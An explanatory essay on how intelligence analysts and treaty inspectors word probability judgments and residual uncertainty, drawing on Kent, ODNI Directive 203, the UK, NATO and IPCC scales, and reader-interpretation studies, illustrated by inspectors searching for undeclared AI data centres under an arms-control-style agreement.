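# Expressing residual uncertainty in intelligence and verification judgments

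## Judgments, findings and residual uncertainty

Intelligence agencies and treaty inspectorates often have to report conclusions that could be wrong. For example, an agency might tell its government that a rival is probably building a new missile, or an inspectorate might tell its member states that it saw no sign of a banned programme. In both cases, some doubt remains even after staff have carefully weighed all the available evidence. This doubt is called residual uncertainty, and most readers can judge how large it is only from the wording of the conclusion.

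Suppose that, under an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), a group of states has promised to report every large AI data center on its territory, and inspectors check. They spend six months on one country, visiting the reported sites, going through electricity records, studying satellite images and interviewing engineers, and they find no unreported data centers. They now have to write one sentence to the other governments, which will use it to help decide whether to keep limiting their own AI programs. The inspectors can truthfully write that they found no unreported data centers. It may well also be true that there are none, but six months of looking can't establish that. A busy minister could easily take the two statements to mean the same thing.

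### Who writes the conclusion, and who reads it

An intelligence judgment is an inference from evidence that is partial and possibly deceptive. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the United States' intelligence agencies, sets the country's rules for writing one. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines a judgment as a conclusion based on intelligence information, analysis and assumptions, where an assumption is a supposition that frames or supports the argument. Analysts must state an assumption when the argument depends on it, and explain how the judgment would be affected if it is wrong. An analyst looking for a hidden data center might assume that nobody could run a large one without new power lines. If the owners have installed their own gas turbines, the lack of new power lines is very weak evidence that no data center exists. ODNI also tells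 analysts to consider denial and deception, meaning efforts to hide the truth from collectors or feed them false information.

Analysts write their judgments for officials of their own government, whom ODNI calls "customers". According to the journal article *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, a critical part of intelligence agencies' work is to help policymakers form assumptions about the likelihood and consequences of various events. Such uncertain judgments are known as estimative intelligence.

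Unlike intelligence judgments, verification findings are results that inspectors reach under rights of access to which the inspected state has agreed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, has the longest experience with such findings, and its access rights are quite narrow. According to the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, inspectors on a routine visit under the standard agreement may go only to agreed points in a facility and to its records. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information.

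Those rights heavily affect what the inspectors can conclude. For 2024, the IAEA counted 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others it could conclude this only about declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether any undeclared material existed. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA's board, the EU also distinguished assurance about declared material from assurance that nothing undeclared exists. It repeated the count of 75 and put the number of states still under evaluation at 63.

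The head of the IAEA reports the agency's findings once a year to its Board of Governors, on which member governments sit. The inspected state also receives its own statement of results, usually within 60 days of an inspection, whereas the target of an intelligence judgment rarely gets to read it.

Findings and judgments both combine evidence with inference. The IAEA bases its conclusion that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use on having found no indication that "in its judgement" would raise a concern, and it also weighs information that other states have collected by their own means. A finding that something is absent always involves some inference. The AI inspectors in the example would be in the same position, except that they hold agreed rights of entry and must defend their finding to the government they inspected.

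### Why the inspectors look for undeclared compute

The inspectors are counting AI compute, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define as "the physical computers used for AI activities". In practice, this means specialised chips and the data centers that house them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains why verification might start with compute. Developers of the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of it, and the equipment is bulky enough to detect and can be counted. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them.

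Chips differ a good deal in speed, so a bare count can mislead. The usual fix is the H100-equivalent, a unit equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 5,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. (The conversion is a bit rough, since a chip can be twice as fast at one kind of calculation and not at another.)

Inspecting only the sites that governments report would not be enough, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) show in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They split the verifier's job into checking that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. For declared uses, the verifier asks whether the developer did what it reported and whether the rules allow it. Undeclared use could take place in a known data center that also does unreported work, or in a data center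 that nobody reported. By "large-scale" they mean roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and they include chips spread over many buildings if one organisation controls them.

Verifiers can conclude that every use complies only if they check both that the declared uses comply and that there are no undeclared ones. Without the second check, a government could keep spotless records at its known sites and carry out the forbidden work somewhere else. Baker and colleagues make the general point that someone set on cheating will pick the route where detection is least likely, so the system's chance of catching a cheat is roughly that of its weakest check. The search for hidden data centers could easily be the weakest. Scher and Thiergart think that covert sites may be hard to detect and would rather have verifiers follow the chips from the factory onwards.

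### What a failed search does to a probability

When an inspector puts the chance that a country has a hidden data center at 10 percent, the number is a degree of belief, not a frequency, because the data center either exists or doesn't, and some people in the country know which. It is how strongly someone with the inspector's evidence should expect the data center to exist. An inspector with a 10 percent degree of belief should regard nine to one against as fair odds for a bet that it exists.

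*Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent's essay on the language of American intelligence estimates, distinguishes things that are knowable but that analysts know badly from things that nobody can know yet. His example of the unknowable was a decision that the Soviet leadership might not have made. The existence of a hidden data center is knowable, but whether the government will decide to build one next year may not be, even to the government. Kent thought the analyst's duty in both cases was to decide how likely the thing was and find words that conveyed exactly that judgment.

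Degrees of belief should change in response to evidence, including a search that finds nothing. The probability someone gives a statement before considering a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior.

A woman comes back from a trip and can't find her passport. She thinks it is equally likely to be in her flat or at the hotel, so her prior for the flat is 50 percent. Her flat is untidy, and she estimates that an hour's search would have an 80 percent chance of finding the passport if it were there, which is the detection probability. She searches for an hour and finds nothing.

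Of a hundred people in her situation, fifty would have the passport in the flat, and forty of them would find it while ten overlooked it. The other fifty would have it at the hotel and find nothing. The passport is therefore in the flat in ten of the sixty failed searches, so her posterior should be ten in sixty, or about 17 percent. With a prior *p* and a detection probability *d*, the posterior after a failed search is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). It is zero only if *d* is exactly 1, meaning the search could not have missed the passport, or if *p* is 0, meaning she was certain from the start that it wasn't there.

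Searching again can help less than one might hope. If a second hour has an independent 80 percent chance of success, her probability falls to about 4 percent. But if the first hour could only have missed the passport because it had slipped behind a drawer where she never thinks of looking, the second hour will miss it too, and her probability should stay at 17 percent.

The prior also matters a lot. The same failed hour of searching would leave her 64 percent sure that the passport was in the flat if she had begun 90 percent sure, and about 2 percent sure if she had begun at 10 percent. Two governments that agree on how good an inspection was can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same clean result if one trusted the inspected state beforehand and the other did not.

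For inspectors, the detection probability of a search is the chance that it would have found a facility of a given size if one existed. It combines the chance that they look in the right place, which the IAEA calls selection, with the chance that they recognise what they see, which it calls identification. If analysts study satellite images of half the places where a data center could stand, and would recognise a disguised one 80 percent of the time, their detection probability is 40 percent. When the IAEA samples declared nuclear material, it commonly plans for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, depending on how much is at stake. Even at 90 percent, the non-detection probability, or chance of missing a diversion, is one in ten. In safeguards work, the IAEA's glossary says in effect, failing to show that material is missing amounts to concluding that nobody diverted it. A statistician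 might object, because a diversion could have gone undetected.

Those percentages apply to containers in a known store. A hidden facility could be anywhere in the country, and nobody has a full list of the clues that would give one away. Listner, Canty and colleagues report in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* that, for these reasons, nuclear inspectorates had long regarded the detection probability for undeclared sites as impossible to quantify. They think it is worth trying anyway, since otherwise nobody can justify how much of the budget to spend looking for secret sites. One of their methods updates probabilities by the same rule as the passport example, but they admit that it has no good source for the prior. Treating states equally would mean giving them all the same prior, which they concede hardly reflects reality.

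### What a minister may want to know

A government that receives the inspectors' sentence can reply in several ways. Baker and colleagues list some replies to ambiguous signs, from asking for clarification, through a focused investigation, to demanding that the other side pause its AI clusters for a while. To choose sensibly among these, or to decide to do nothing, a minister may want to know how probable a hidden data center is, how good the evidence is, and what the search could have missed. The answers to these three questions diverge more often than one would expect.

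The minister needs the probability to weigh the consequences of acting against those of being deceived. No inspectorate will reduce it to zero. The IAEA says that it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI verifier might accept 90 percent credence in each thing it checks. Whether 90 percent is enough depends on the stakes, so more inspections won't settle the question.

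The quality of the evidence is separate from the probability, because very different evidence can lead to the same number. The woman who has searched her flat puts the chance that her passport is there at 17 percent. Her brother gives the same figure without having looked anywhere, because he knows that she tends to leave things in hotels. An hour's search would teach him a lot, and her rather less. American analysts express the quality of their evidence as a confidence level (high, moderate or low), which ODNI keeps separate from the likelihood of the event. They have not always done so carefully. The National Intelligence University counts the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those with unexplained confidence language.

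How much a failed search should change a judgment depends on what the search could have missed. The woman's hour-long search might have had an 80 percent chance of finding a passport in the flat but only a 10 percent chance of finding an earring. If she had thought there was a 50 percent chance that the earring was there, not finding it should lower that only to about 47 percent. Large data centers are likewise easier to find than small ones. A campus of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs a heavy power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, much of it visible from above, while 2,000 could sit in an ordinary warehouse. Inspectors may also have had no access to military bases, and satellite images from March can't show a building that went up in June. A minister who is worried about the warehouse may therefore have learned almost nothing from the six months of inspection, even though "we found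 no unreported data centers" sounds as if it applied equally to the warehouse and the campus.

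## Probability words and the United States analytic standard

A minister who reads "We found no unreported data centers" cannot tell how likely it is that one exists. An intelligence analyst would normally add a probability, which could be, for example, a precise value such as 0.5, a range such as 0.3 to 0.6, or a phrase such as "not very likely" (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015, *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*). American and British agencies mostly use phrases, and both governments publish tables that give each phrase a range of percentages. The idea of such a table goes back at least to a misunderstanding in 1951.

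### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. It stated that the agencies could not determine which course the Kremlin was likely to take, but that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw such documents. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the board had had in mind. Kent replied that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

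Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. Their answers all differed somewhat, ranging from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. He and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, found this more worrying than the State Department's misreading. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in its series, and the board might have spent five months agreeing on little more than wording.

The vagueness of the phrase probably made the estimate easier to approve. A member who put the chance at one in five and another who put it at four in five could both accept "serious possibility". If they had had to agree on a number, they would have found out in the meeting how far apart they were.

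### Kent's scale and the "poets"

Kent and Foster began with the word "possible". Kent wrote that in a race with ten horses, it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs, but the odds against that horse are overwhelming. "Possible" is true of every horse, so it doesn't convey the odds. He wanted analysts to reserve the word for important things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they can't estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because the adjective suggested odds that "possibility" doesn't convey.

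The two men drew up a table for everything whose odds analysts could estimate. Their first attempt started from eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They dropped it because the evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions, and readers would not have noticed them. The second attempt started from the numbers and had only five steps. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" meant 50 and "probably not" meant 30, both give or take about 10. "Almost certainly not" meant 7, give or take about 5. Certainty and impossibility were at the two ends, outside the range where analysts make estimates.

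The table has no phrase for probabilities between 12 and 20 percent. In a note to readers, Kent defined "unlikely" as about one chance in four, although the table gives 30 percent for the equivalent phrase. In the same note, he gave an example relevant to any negative finding. If an estimate said that Castro would almost certainly not try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, Kent wanted readers to understand that there was still an appreciable chance, perhaps 5 percent, that Castro would try.

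Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the idea. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and admitted that he meant the first label as a mild insult. One poet accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets wanted to keep expressions like "may well" and "distinctly possible", which let a writer hint at odds when the evidence wouldn't support a definite word like "probably". Kent thought these expressions let writers imply a judgment without stating it.

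Kent conceded one of the poets' arguments, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning of a word however carefully the writer chose it. I think this is the stronger part of the poets' case, but it does little to defend the vague phrases. If readers won't learn what "probable" stands for, a writer can print the number next to it, but to do the same for "may well" the writer must first decide what the number is.

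Kent never got his official vocabulary. A few people pasted the chart on their office walls, others laughed at it, and he resorted to nagging his associates. Even people who liked fixed scales used different ones. Photo-interpreters, who identify objects in reconnaissance pictures, wrote "possible" for roughly what Kent called probable, and "probable" for what he called almost certain.

### Directive 203

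American agencies returned to the problem only occasionally over the following decades. The National Intelligence University describes a 1976 trial in which the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the probability of a judgment as a percentage and used letters to show confidence in the source material. The agency later dropped the system. In 1984, after a contentious estimate of Soviet chemical weapons, an interagency committee drew up a table that matched likelihood phrases to numeric ranges. Lasting change came after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty, and in 2007 ODNI issued *Analytic Standards*, formally Intelligence Community Directive 203.

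The January 2015 version of the standard contains the current scale. Analysts must use one of its two sets of terms to express likelihood.

| Probability | One set of terms | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 01–05% | almost no chance | remote |
| 05–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable (improbably) |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable (probably) |
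| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain(ly) | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of terms. A reader who saw "remote" on one page and "almost no chance" on the next might reasonably think the analyst meant two different probabilities. Analysts who mix them must include a disclaimer that the terms indicate the same probability. They don't have to print the percentages, although experiments suggest that readers who see only the words often supply quite different numbers. Neighbouring bands share their boundaries, so a judgment of exactly 20 percent could be "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

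Choosing the word is only part of the duty. Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty, such as the type, age and amount of the information, gaps in what they know, or the nature of the question. They should explain how it affects the judgment. Where appropriate, they should name indicators, meaning developments that would make them more or less certain. (A separate rule keeps confidence levels out of any sentence that states a likelihood.)

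Suppose an analyst judges it very unlikely that a country has a hidden data center. The analyst might add that the newest satellite images date from March, and that the judgment depends heavily on the assumption that a large site needs new power lines. Useful indicators of a hidden site might be a large order for gas turbines, or a shipment of chips that left the factory and never reached a declared site. If last year's report had called a hidden data center "unlikely", the analyst would also have to explain the change to "very unlikely".

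The 2015 text of Directive 203 appears to be still in force. Minor amendments since then concern analysts' annual training and the official who handles complaints about analysis, and do not change the scale. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, included the directive in April 2026, under a notice that all the policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still listed it in July 2026.

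How closely analysts follow the scale is less clear. In the Cipher Brief opinion article *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the scale, and that analysts often wrote "likely" without consulting it. If that is typical, readers can't safely assume that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent.

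The same author proposes four bands instead of seven, arguing that analysts can't make such fine distinctions and would use a simpler tool more often. The usability argument is reasonable. The author's further claim that broader bands would be more accurate is weaker, since a broad band is right more often partly because it commits the analyst to less. One proposed term is "possible", for 30 to 50 percent, which is exactly the use of the word that Kent was trying to eliminate.

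### The same word on four scales

Britain has its own scale, the Probability Yardstick. According to a UK government news story, Defence Intelligence developed the original in the early 2000s. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the present version, which also has seven bands, but with gaps between them. The yardstick has analysts express judgments in words rather than numbers so that readers won't take them to be more precise than they are, as most don't rest on quantitative data. The fixed list is also meant to stop analysts from writing sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgments but aren't.

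NATO's intelligence doctrine has used five probability bands. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a scale for scientific findings.

| ODNI | UK government | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, 1–5% | remote chance, above 0 to about 5% | highly unlikely, under 10% | exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| very unlikely, 5–20% | highly unlikely, about 10–20% | (no separate term) | very unlikely, 0–10% |
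| unlikely, 20–45% | unlikely, about 25–35% | unlikely, 10–40% | unlikely, 0–33% |
| roughly even chance, 45–55% | realistic possibility, about 40% to under 50% | even chance, 40–60% | about as likely as not, 33–66% |
| likely, 55–80% | likely or probable, about 55–75% | likely, 60–90% | likely, 66–100% |
| very likely, 80–95% | highly likely, about 80–90% | (no separate term) | very likely, 90–100% |
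| almost certain, 95–99% | almost certain, about 95% to under 100% | highly likely, over 90% | virtually certain, 99–100% |

If there is a 15 percent chance that a country is hiding a data center, an American analyst would call that very unlikely and a British analyst would call it highly unlikely, while on the NATO and IPCC scales it is unlikely. Using the same phrase for different probabilities is a worse problem. "Highly unlikely" means about 10 to 20 percent in a British report and under 10 percent in a NATO one, so a British officer who moved to a NATO post and kept using the British definitions could easily overstate or understate a risk by a factor of three. An inspectorate for an AI agreement would probably recruit people trained on several of these scales.

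The IPCC's ranges also differ in that they overlap. "Unlikely" extends down to zero, so it covers something with a 1 percent chance, whereas an American analyst who writes "unlikely" means at least 20 percent. Overlapping ranges suit a researcher who can defend only an upper or a lower limit. After a search that finds nothing, inspectors may often be able to argue that the chance of a hidden site is at most 5 percent but not that it is at least 1 percent.

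### Where negative findings fall

After a thorough search finds nothing, the probability of a hidden facility should usually be low, where the American scale is rather crude. The lowest band runs from 1 to 5 percent, so its highest value is five times its lowest. In the middle band, which runs from 45 to 55 percent, the highest value is only about 1.2 times the lowest.

Suppose the inspectors thought there was a 10 percent chance of a hidden data center before they searched and found nothing. If their search had a detection probability of 60 percent, the chance falls to about 4.3 percent. If it had a detection probability of 90 percent, the chance falls to about 1.1 percent. An analyst would write "almost no chance" in both cases, so a minister could not tell from the wording that the remaining chance was about a quarter as high after the better search. With a detection probability of 95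 percent, the remaining chance is about 0.6 percent, for which the scale has no term.

Small chances that individual states are cheating can add up to a large chance that at least one is. Suppose an agreement has 20 members, and analysts put the chance that each is cheating at 3 percent, which is "almost no chance" on the standard's scale. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 20 are complying is 0.97 to the 20th power, or about 54 percent. The chance that at least one is cheating is therefore about 46 percent, which is a "roughly even chance" on the same scale.

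The result depends heavily on where in the band the 20 judgments lie. At 1 percent each, the chance of at least one cheat is about 18 percent, or "very unlikely". At 5 percent each, it is about 64 percent, or "likely". A reader who sees only "almost no chance" 20 times therefore can't tell which of four terms applies to the group.

Independence is a strong assumption, because if one state cheats, others may hear of it and follow. If either all 20 cheat or none does, the chance of at least one cheating is only 3 percent. If no two states could cheat at the same time, it would be 60 percent. The expected number of states that cheat is 0.6 in all these cases, but a government that would leave the agreement over a single violation cares about the chance of at least one. ODNI already asks for a main message drawn collectively from the separate judgments in a report, so analysts covering 20 states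 should arguably estimate that chance themselves and state it at the top.

### Why the scale stops at 1 and 99

ODNI doesn't explain why its scale leaves out 0 and 100 percent, but there are two plausible reasons. Kent thought analysts should state certainties as plain facts and needn't mention impossibilities, so only the possibilities in between call for odds. Also, under Bayes' rule, an analyst who assigns a probability of exactly 0 to a building's existence can't raise it whatever the evidence, even if inspectors later photograph the building.

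None of this explains why the American scale stops at 1 percent. The British scale covers any chance above 0, and the IPCC has a term for chances below 1 percent. The best argument for the American floor is that analysts can seldom trust their reasoning enough to support a lower figure. Suppose a calculation gives a 0.1 percent chance of a hidden site, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the search had an unnoticed flaw, in which case the figure should have stayed at its earlier 10 percent. The overall chance is then about 1.1 percent, almost all of it from the possible flaw.

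The floor can mislead, though, when rare events have very high stakes. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe justifies roughly ten times as much spending on prevention as a 0.1 percent chance, but an American analyst cannot distinguish the two in words. A British analyst can accurately call both a "remote chance", but that term doesn't distinguish them either. Annual risks also accumulate. Over ten years, an annual chance of 1 percent grows to about 10 percent, and one of 5 percent grows to about 40 percent.

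The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how British emergency planners express the likelihood of each risk as a percentage and score it from 1 to 5. For terrorist and cyber attacks, they use the intelligence yardstick, weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the targets' vulnerability, and again arrive at a percentage. Directive 203 does not prevent an American analyst from similarly adding "about 1 in 50" after "almost no chance". For a clean search, this would often be worth doing, provided the analyst can say where the number comes from.

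Inspectors sometimes cannot defend any number, for example when their search could barely have detected a small site and they have no good prior. Kent would have let them write only that a hidden site is possible. ODNI's scale has no term for odds that nobody can estimate, and under the directive, analysts are not supposed to avoid difficult judgments just because they might be wrong. Kent knew this pressure from officials who demanded figures that the evidence couldn't support. His colleagues sometimes called the resulting figures an assumption for planning, and once printed a red warning over the tables that they should not be used without the accompanying caveats.

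ODNI asks analysts to do more than choose a probability word when an improbable event could have a large impact. They should also assess plausible alternatives to their main judgment and identify indicators that would make those alternatives more likely. An analyst who sees almost no chance of a hidden campus would still describe how the state could have built one, perhaps on a military base with its own gas turbines, and what signs would reveal it. A minister could then order new satellite images of the bases without knowing whether "almost no chance" means 1 percent or 5.

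## How readers understand probability words and numbers

A minister who reads "almost no chance" may take it to mean 1 percent, 5 percent or something much higher. Since Kent's time, researchers have studied this by asking people to translate such phrases into numbers. Some studies tested working intelligence analysts and officials. Others tested members of the public, who are easier to recruit but may interpret such phrases differently from people who see them every week.

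### Analysts and policy officers

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey of 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts matched 41 expressions to probabilities from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten, and the policy officers did the same for a shorter list. An expression counted as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer and few declined to give a number.

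Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. "Unlikely" passed, with 20 percent as the most common answer in both groups. "Probably" also passed, with a most common answer of 75 percent among analysts and 70 percent among policy officers. "Serious possibility", the phrase that had troubled Kent, failed. Only about half of each group gave an answer near the most common one, which was 60 percent for analysts and 70 percent for policy officers.

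Wark concluded that policy officers consistently gave lower numbers than analysts, but the gaps were clearest for high-probability phrases such as "highly likely" (80 for policy officers, 90 for analysts) and "undoubtedly" (90 and 100). The two groups' most common answers were the same for "unlikely" and "some slight chance".

Kent wanted analysts to write "possible" only when they could not estimate the odds, but the most common answer for "possibly" in both groups was 50, and about half the respondents were within ten points of it. An inspector who writes that a hidden data center is possible, meaning that nobody can say how probable it is, might leave many readers thinking the chance is about even. An answer of 50 is a bit ambiguous, because a marked range counted as its midpoint. Someone who thought "possibly" covered anything from 10 to 90 would also have counted as 50.

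The survey also included phrases in sentences from real intelligence documents. Analysts agreed fairly well that "we believe" something "will not be" so meant a probability of about 80 percent. Only 63 percent of the policy officers gave a similar figure, which is below the threshold for agreement. If inspectors write "we believe there are no unreported data centers," their colleagues could therefore understand the phrase better than their readers do.

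Wark admitted that the survey was informal, and that people who disliked putting numbers on words had probably not replied. That would make the agreement look stronger than it was.

### Scales built from ordinary usage

Directive 203 gives each phrase a range that its drafters chose. Ho and colleagues instead based their ranges on what analysts already took the phrases to mean. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. An analyst might rate 70 percent as a perfect substitute for "likely", 60 as a good one and 30 as useless. The researchers averaged the ratings to produce a curve for each phrase, and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed.

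The researchers then tried the new scale on 27 British analysts. On average, 79 percent of the analysts' readings fell within the new ranges, against 53 percent for the American scale and 56 percent for the British one then in use. For most phrases, their readings were closer to the American scale than to the British one. The method also worked when members of the public read climate reports. A scale built from American respondents' usage covered 50 percent of British readings and 45 percent of Australian ones, while the IPCC's scale covered about a quarter, even though these readers could consult the IPCC's table.

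A scale based on how people use probability phrases also keeps the flaws in that usage. On average, the Canadian analysts matched "remote chance" to 23 percent and the British analysts matched it to 17 percent, close to the figures the same people gave for the next phrase up. If usage decided what "remote chance" means, agencies would have no phrase for a 2 percent chance, and inspectors who have searched carefully will need one. Ho and colleagues also tried a shorter scale that left out "remote chance."

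### The pull towards the middle

Readers often take a phrase for a very low probability to mean something much closer to 50%. This is probably the most important misreading for an inspectorate that reports a search that found nothing. Some of the best evidence for it comes from *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025), in which 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets saw a chart of people who might belong to an insurgent group. A phrase such as "likely" or "remote chance" labelled each person's link to the group, and the participants marked how probable they thought membership was.

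The median reading of "remote chance" was 30 percent, although on the British scale it means about 5 percent at most. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 65 percent. "Highly unlikely", which should mean a higher probability than "remote chance", had a median of only 10 percent. A Dutch officer who saw British analysts downgrade a threat from "highly unlikely" to "remote chance" could easily think the risk had tripled.

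English was not these participants' first language, which may explain part of the result. But many readers of an international inspectorate's reports would be in the same position.

Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 members of the British public what the IPCC's phrases meant to them. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" to mean at most 1 percent, but the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 10 percent.

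| Phrase | Intended meaning | Readers | Typical reading | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remote chance | 1–5% (US scale) | Canadian analysts | mean 23% | Ho and colleagues |
| remote chance | under 10% (earlier UK scale) | British analysts | mean 17% | Ho and colleagues |
| remote chance | up to about 5% (present UK scale) | Dutch analysts and cadets | median 30% | Dhami and colleagues |
| highly unlikely | about 10–20% (present UK scale) | Dutch analysts and cadets | median 10% | Dhami and colleagues |
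| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% (IPCC scale) | British public | median 5%, mean 10% | Bodenberger and Thommes |

Careless answers raise the average estimate for low-probability phrases, because someone who misreads a phrase that means 2 percent can be too low by at most two points but too high by as many as 98. That may be why the mean for "exceptionally unlikely" is twice the median. Some people also answer 50 percent when they have no idea what a phrase means. Neither explanation accounts for the Dutch participants' estimates of "remote chance", which at least half of them put at 30 percent or more. Another plausible reason for high estimates is that people seldom mention a chance unless they think it is big enough to matter.

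Misreading a probability phrase can cause a large error. If inspectors describe a 3 percent chance of cheating in each of 20 countries as a "remote chance", a reader who takes the phrase to mean 30 percent expects six cases of cheating instead of 0.6.

This error makes the remaining doubt look larger than the inspectors meant. If they report only "we found no unreported data centers," readers may make the opposite error, because the statement mentions no doubt. Adding "there is a remote chance that one exists" could lead readers to overestimate the doubt instead.

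### Printing the range beside the word

The obvious remedy for misread probability phrases is to define them. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of doing so. The 924 participants, mostly Australian members of the public, each read eight sentences from American intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the phrase. A second could click a link to the Directive 203 table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

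The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader thought "very unlikely" meant 1 to 15 percent and the official range was 5 to 20, the ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, an overlap of about 53 percent. Overlap averaged 32 percent for readers who saw only the phrase, 39 percent with the link, 40 percent with hovering, and 66 percent for those who saw the range in brackets. About half the readers in the link and hovering groups never looked at the range, but even those who did averaged only 44 percent with the link and 49 percent with hovering. An agency that prints its table at the back of a report would probably see similarly low overlap.

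Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought the measure unfair. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent is entirely within the official range of 55 to 80, yet scores only 60 percent because the reader's range is narrower. Mandel and Irwin rescored the Melbourne data by the share of the reader's own range that lay inside the official one. Agreement rose to 82 percent with brackets, about 60 percent with the link and with hovering, and 51 percent without guidance. Brackets were well ahead on both measures. The second measure is arguably the better one for a minister, since the analyst only means that the probability lies somewhere in the band.

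Agreement was worst for "unlikely". Best estimates also varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" (a standard deviation of about 21 points) than for "likely" and "very likely" (about 13). Readers did not pull every phrase towards the middle of the probability scale. They put "almost no chance" above its official range, but they put "unlikely" below the middle of its band, at an average of 29 percent inside sentences and 22 percent on its own. An agency therefore can't correct for readers' habits by shifting all its phrases in one direction.

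Readers can interpret a probability word differently even when a numerical range follows it in brackets. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reviews experiments in which some readers treated the top of a range as the correct value and others relied only on the bottom, so two readers of "very unlikely (5–20%)" could differ by a factor of four. Pairing a word with an exact figure can also backfire. Patients who read a word such as "common" beside a "1 in X" figure gave higher estimates of a cancer treatment's side effects than patients who read only the figure. The order also seems to matter, since forecasters who wrote "unlikely, 20%" lost more credibility after a mistake than those who put the number first.

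### Words that point towards an event or away from it

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw a reader's attention to different things. "There is a small chance that the country has a hidden data center" draws attention to ways it might have one, while "It is unlikely that the country has a hidden data center" draws attention to reasons it wouldn't. Psychologists call the first kind of phrase positive and the second negative, whether or not the event is welcome.

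In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) studied how positive and negative probability phrases affect decisions. In one experiment, as Wintle and colleagues describe it, some participants read that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of being effective, and others read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading the positive phrase. A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability, so different probability estimates cannot easily explain the result. Teigen and Brun (2003) later found that people also rate positive phrases as more optimistic.

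Whether a probability phrase is positive or negative can affect decisions more than the probability readers assign to it. Dhami and Mandel report an experiment in which participants were more willing to recommend a treatment after a positive phrase, although they gave that phrase a lower probability than the negative one. In another experiment, people took more precautions against a climate-related event and raised more false alarms when the forecast used a positive phrase.

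Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey a probability more clearly than a recommendation. This is awkward for intelligence analysts, who are not supposed to recommend policies. An analyst who writes "very unlikely" may be nudging a minister to ignore the matter, while one who writes "a small chance" may be nudging the minister to look into it.

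Almost all the phrases at the low end of the American scale, such as "unlikely", "improbable" and "almost no chance", emphasize that the event may not happen. The British scale switches to more positive wording between 35 percent, which is "unlikely", and 40 percent, which is a "realistic possibility". Dhami and colleagues found that the median Dutch reading of "unlikely" was 30 percent and of "realistic possibility" 60 percent, so a five-point rise in the analyst's judgment could look as if the probability had doubled and passed 50 percent.

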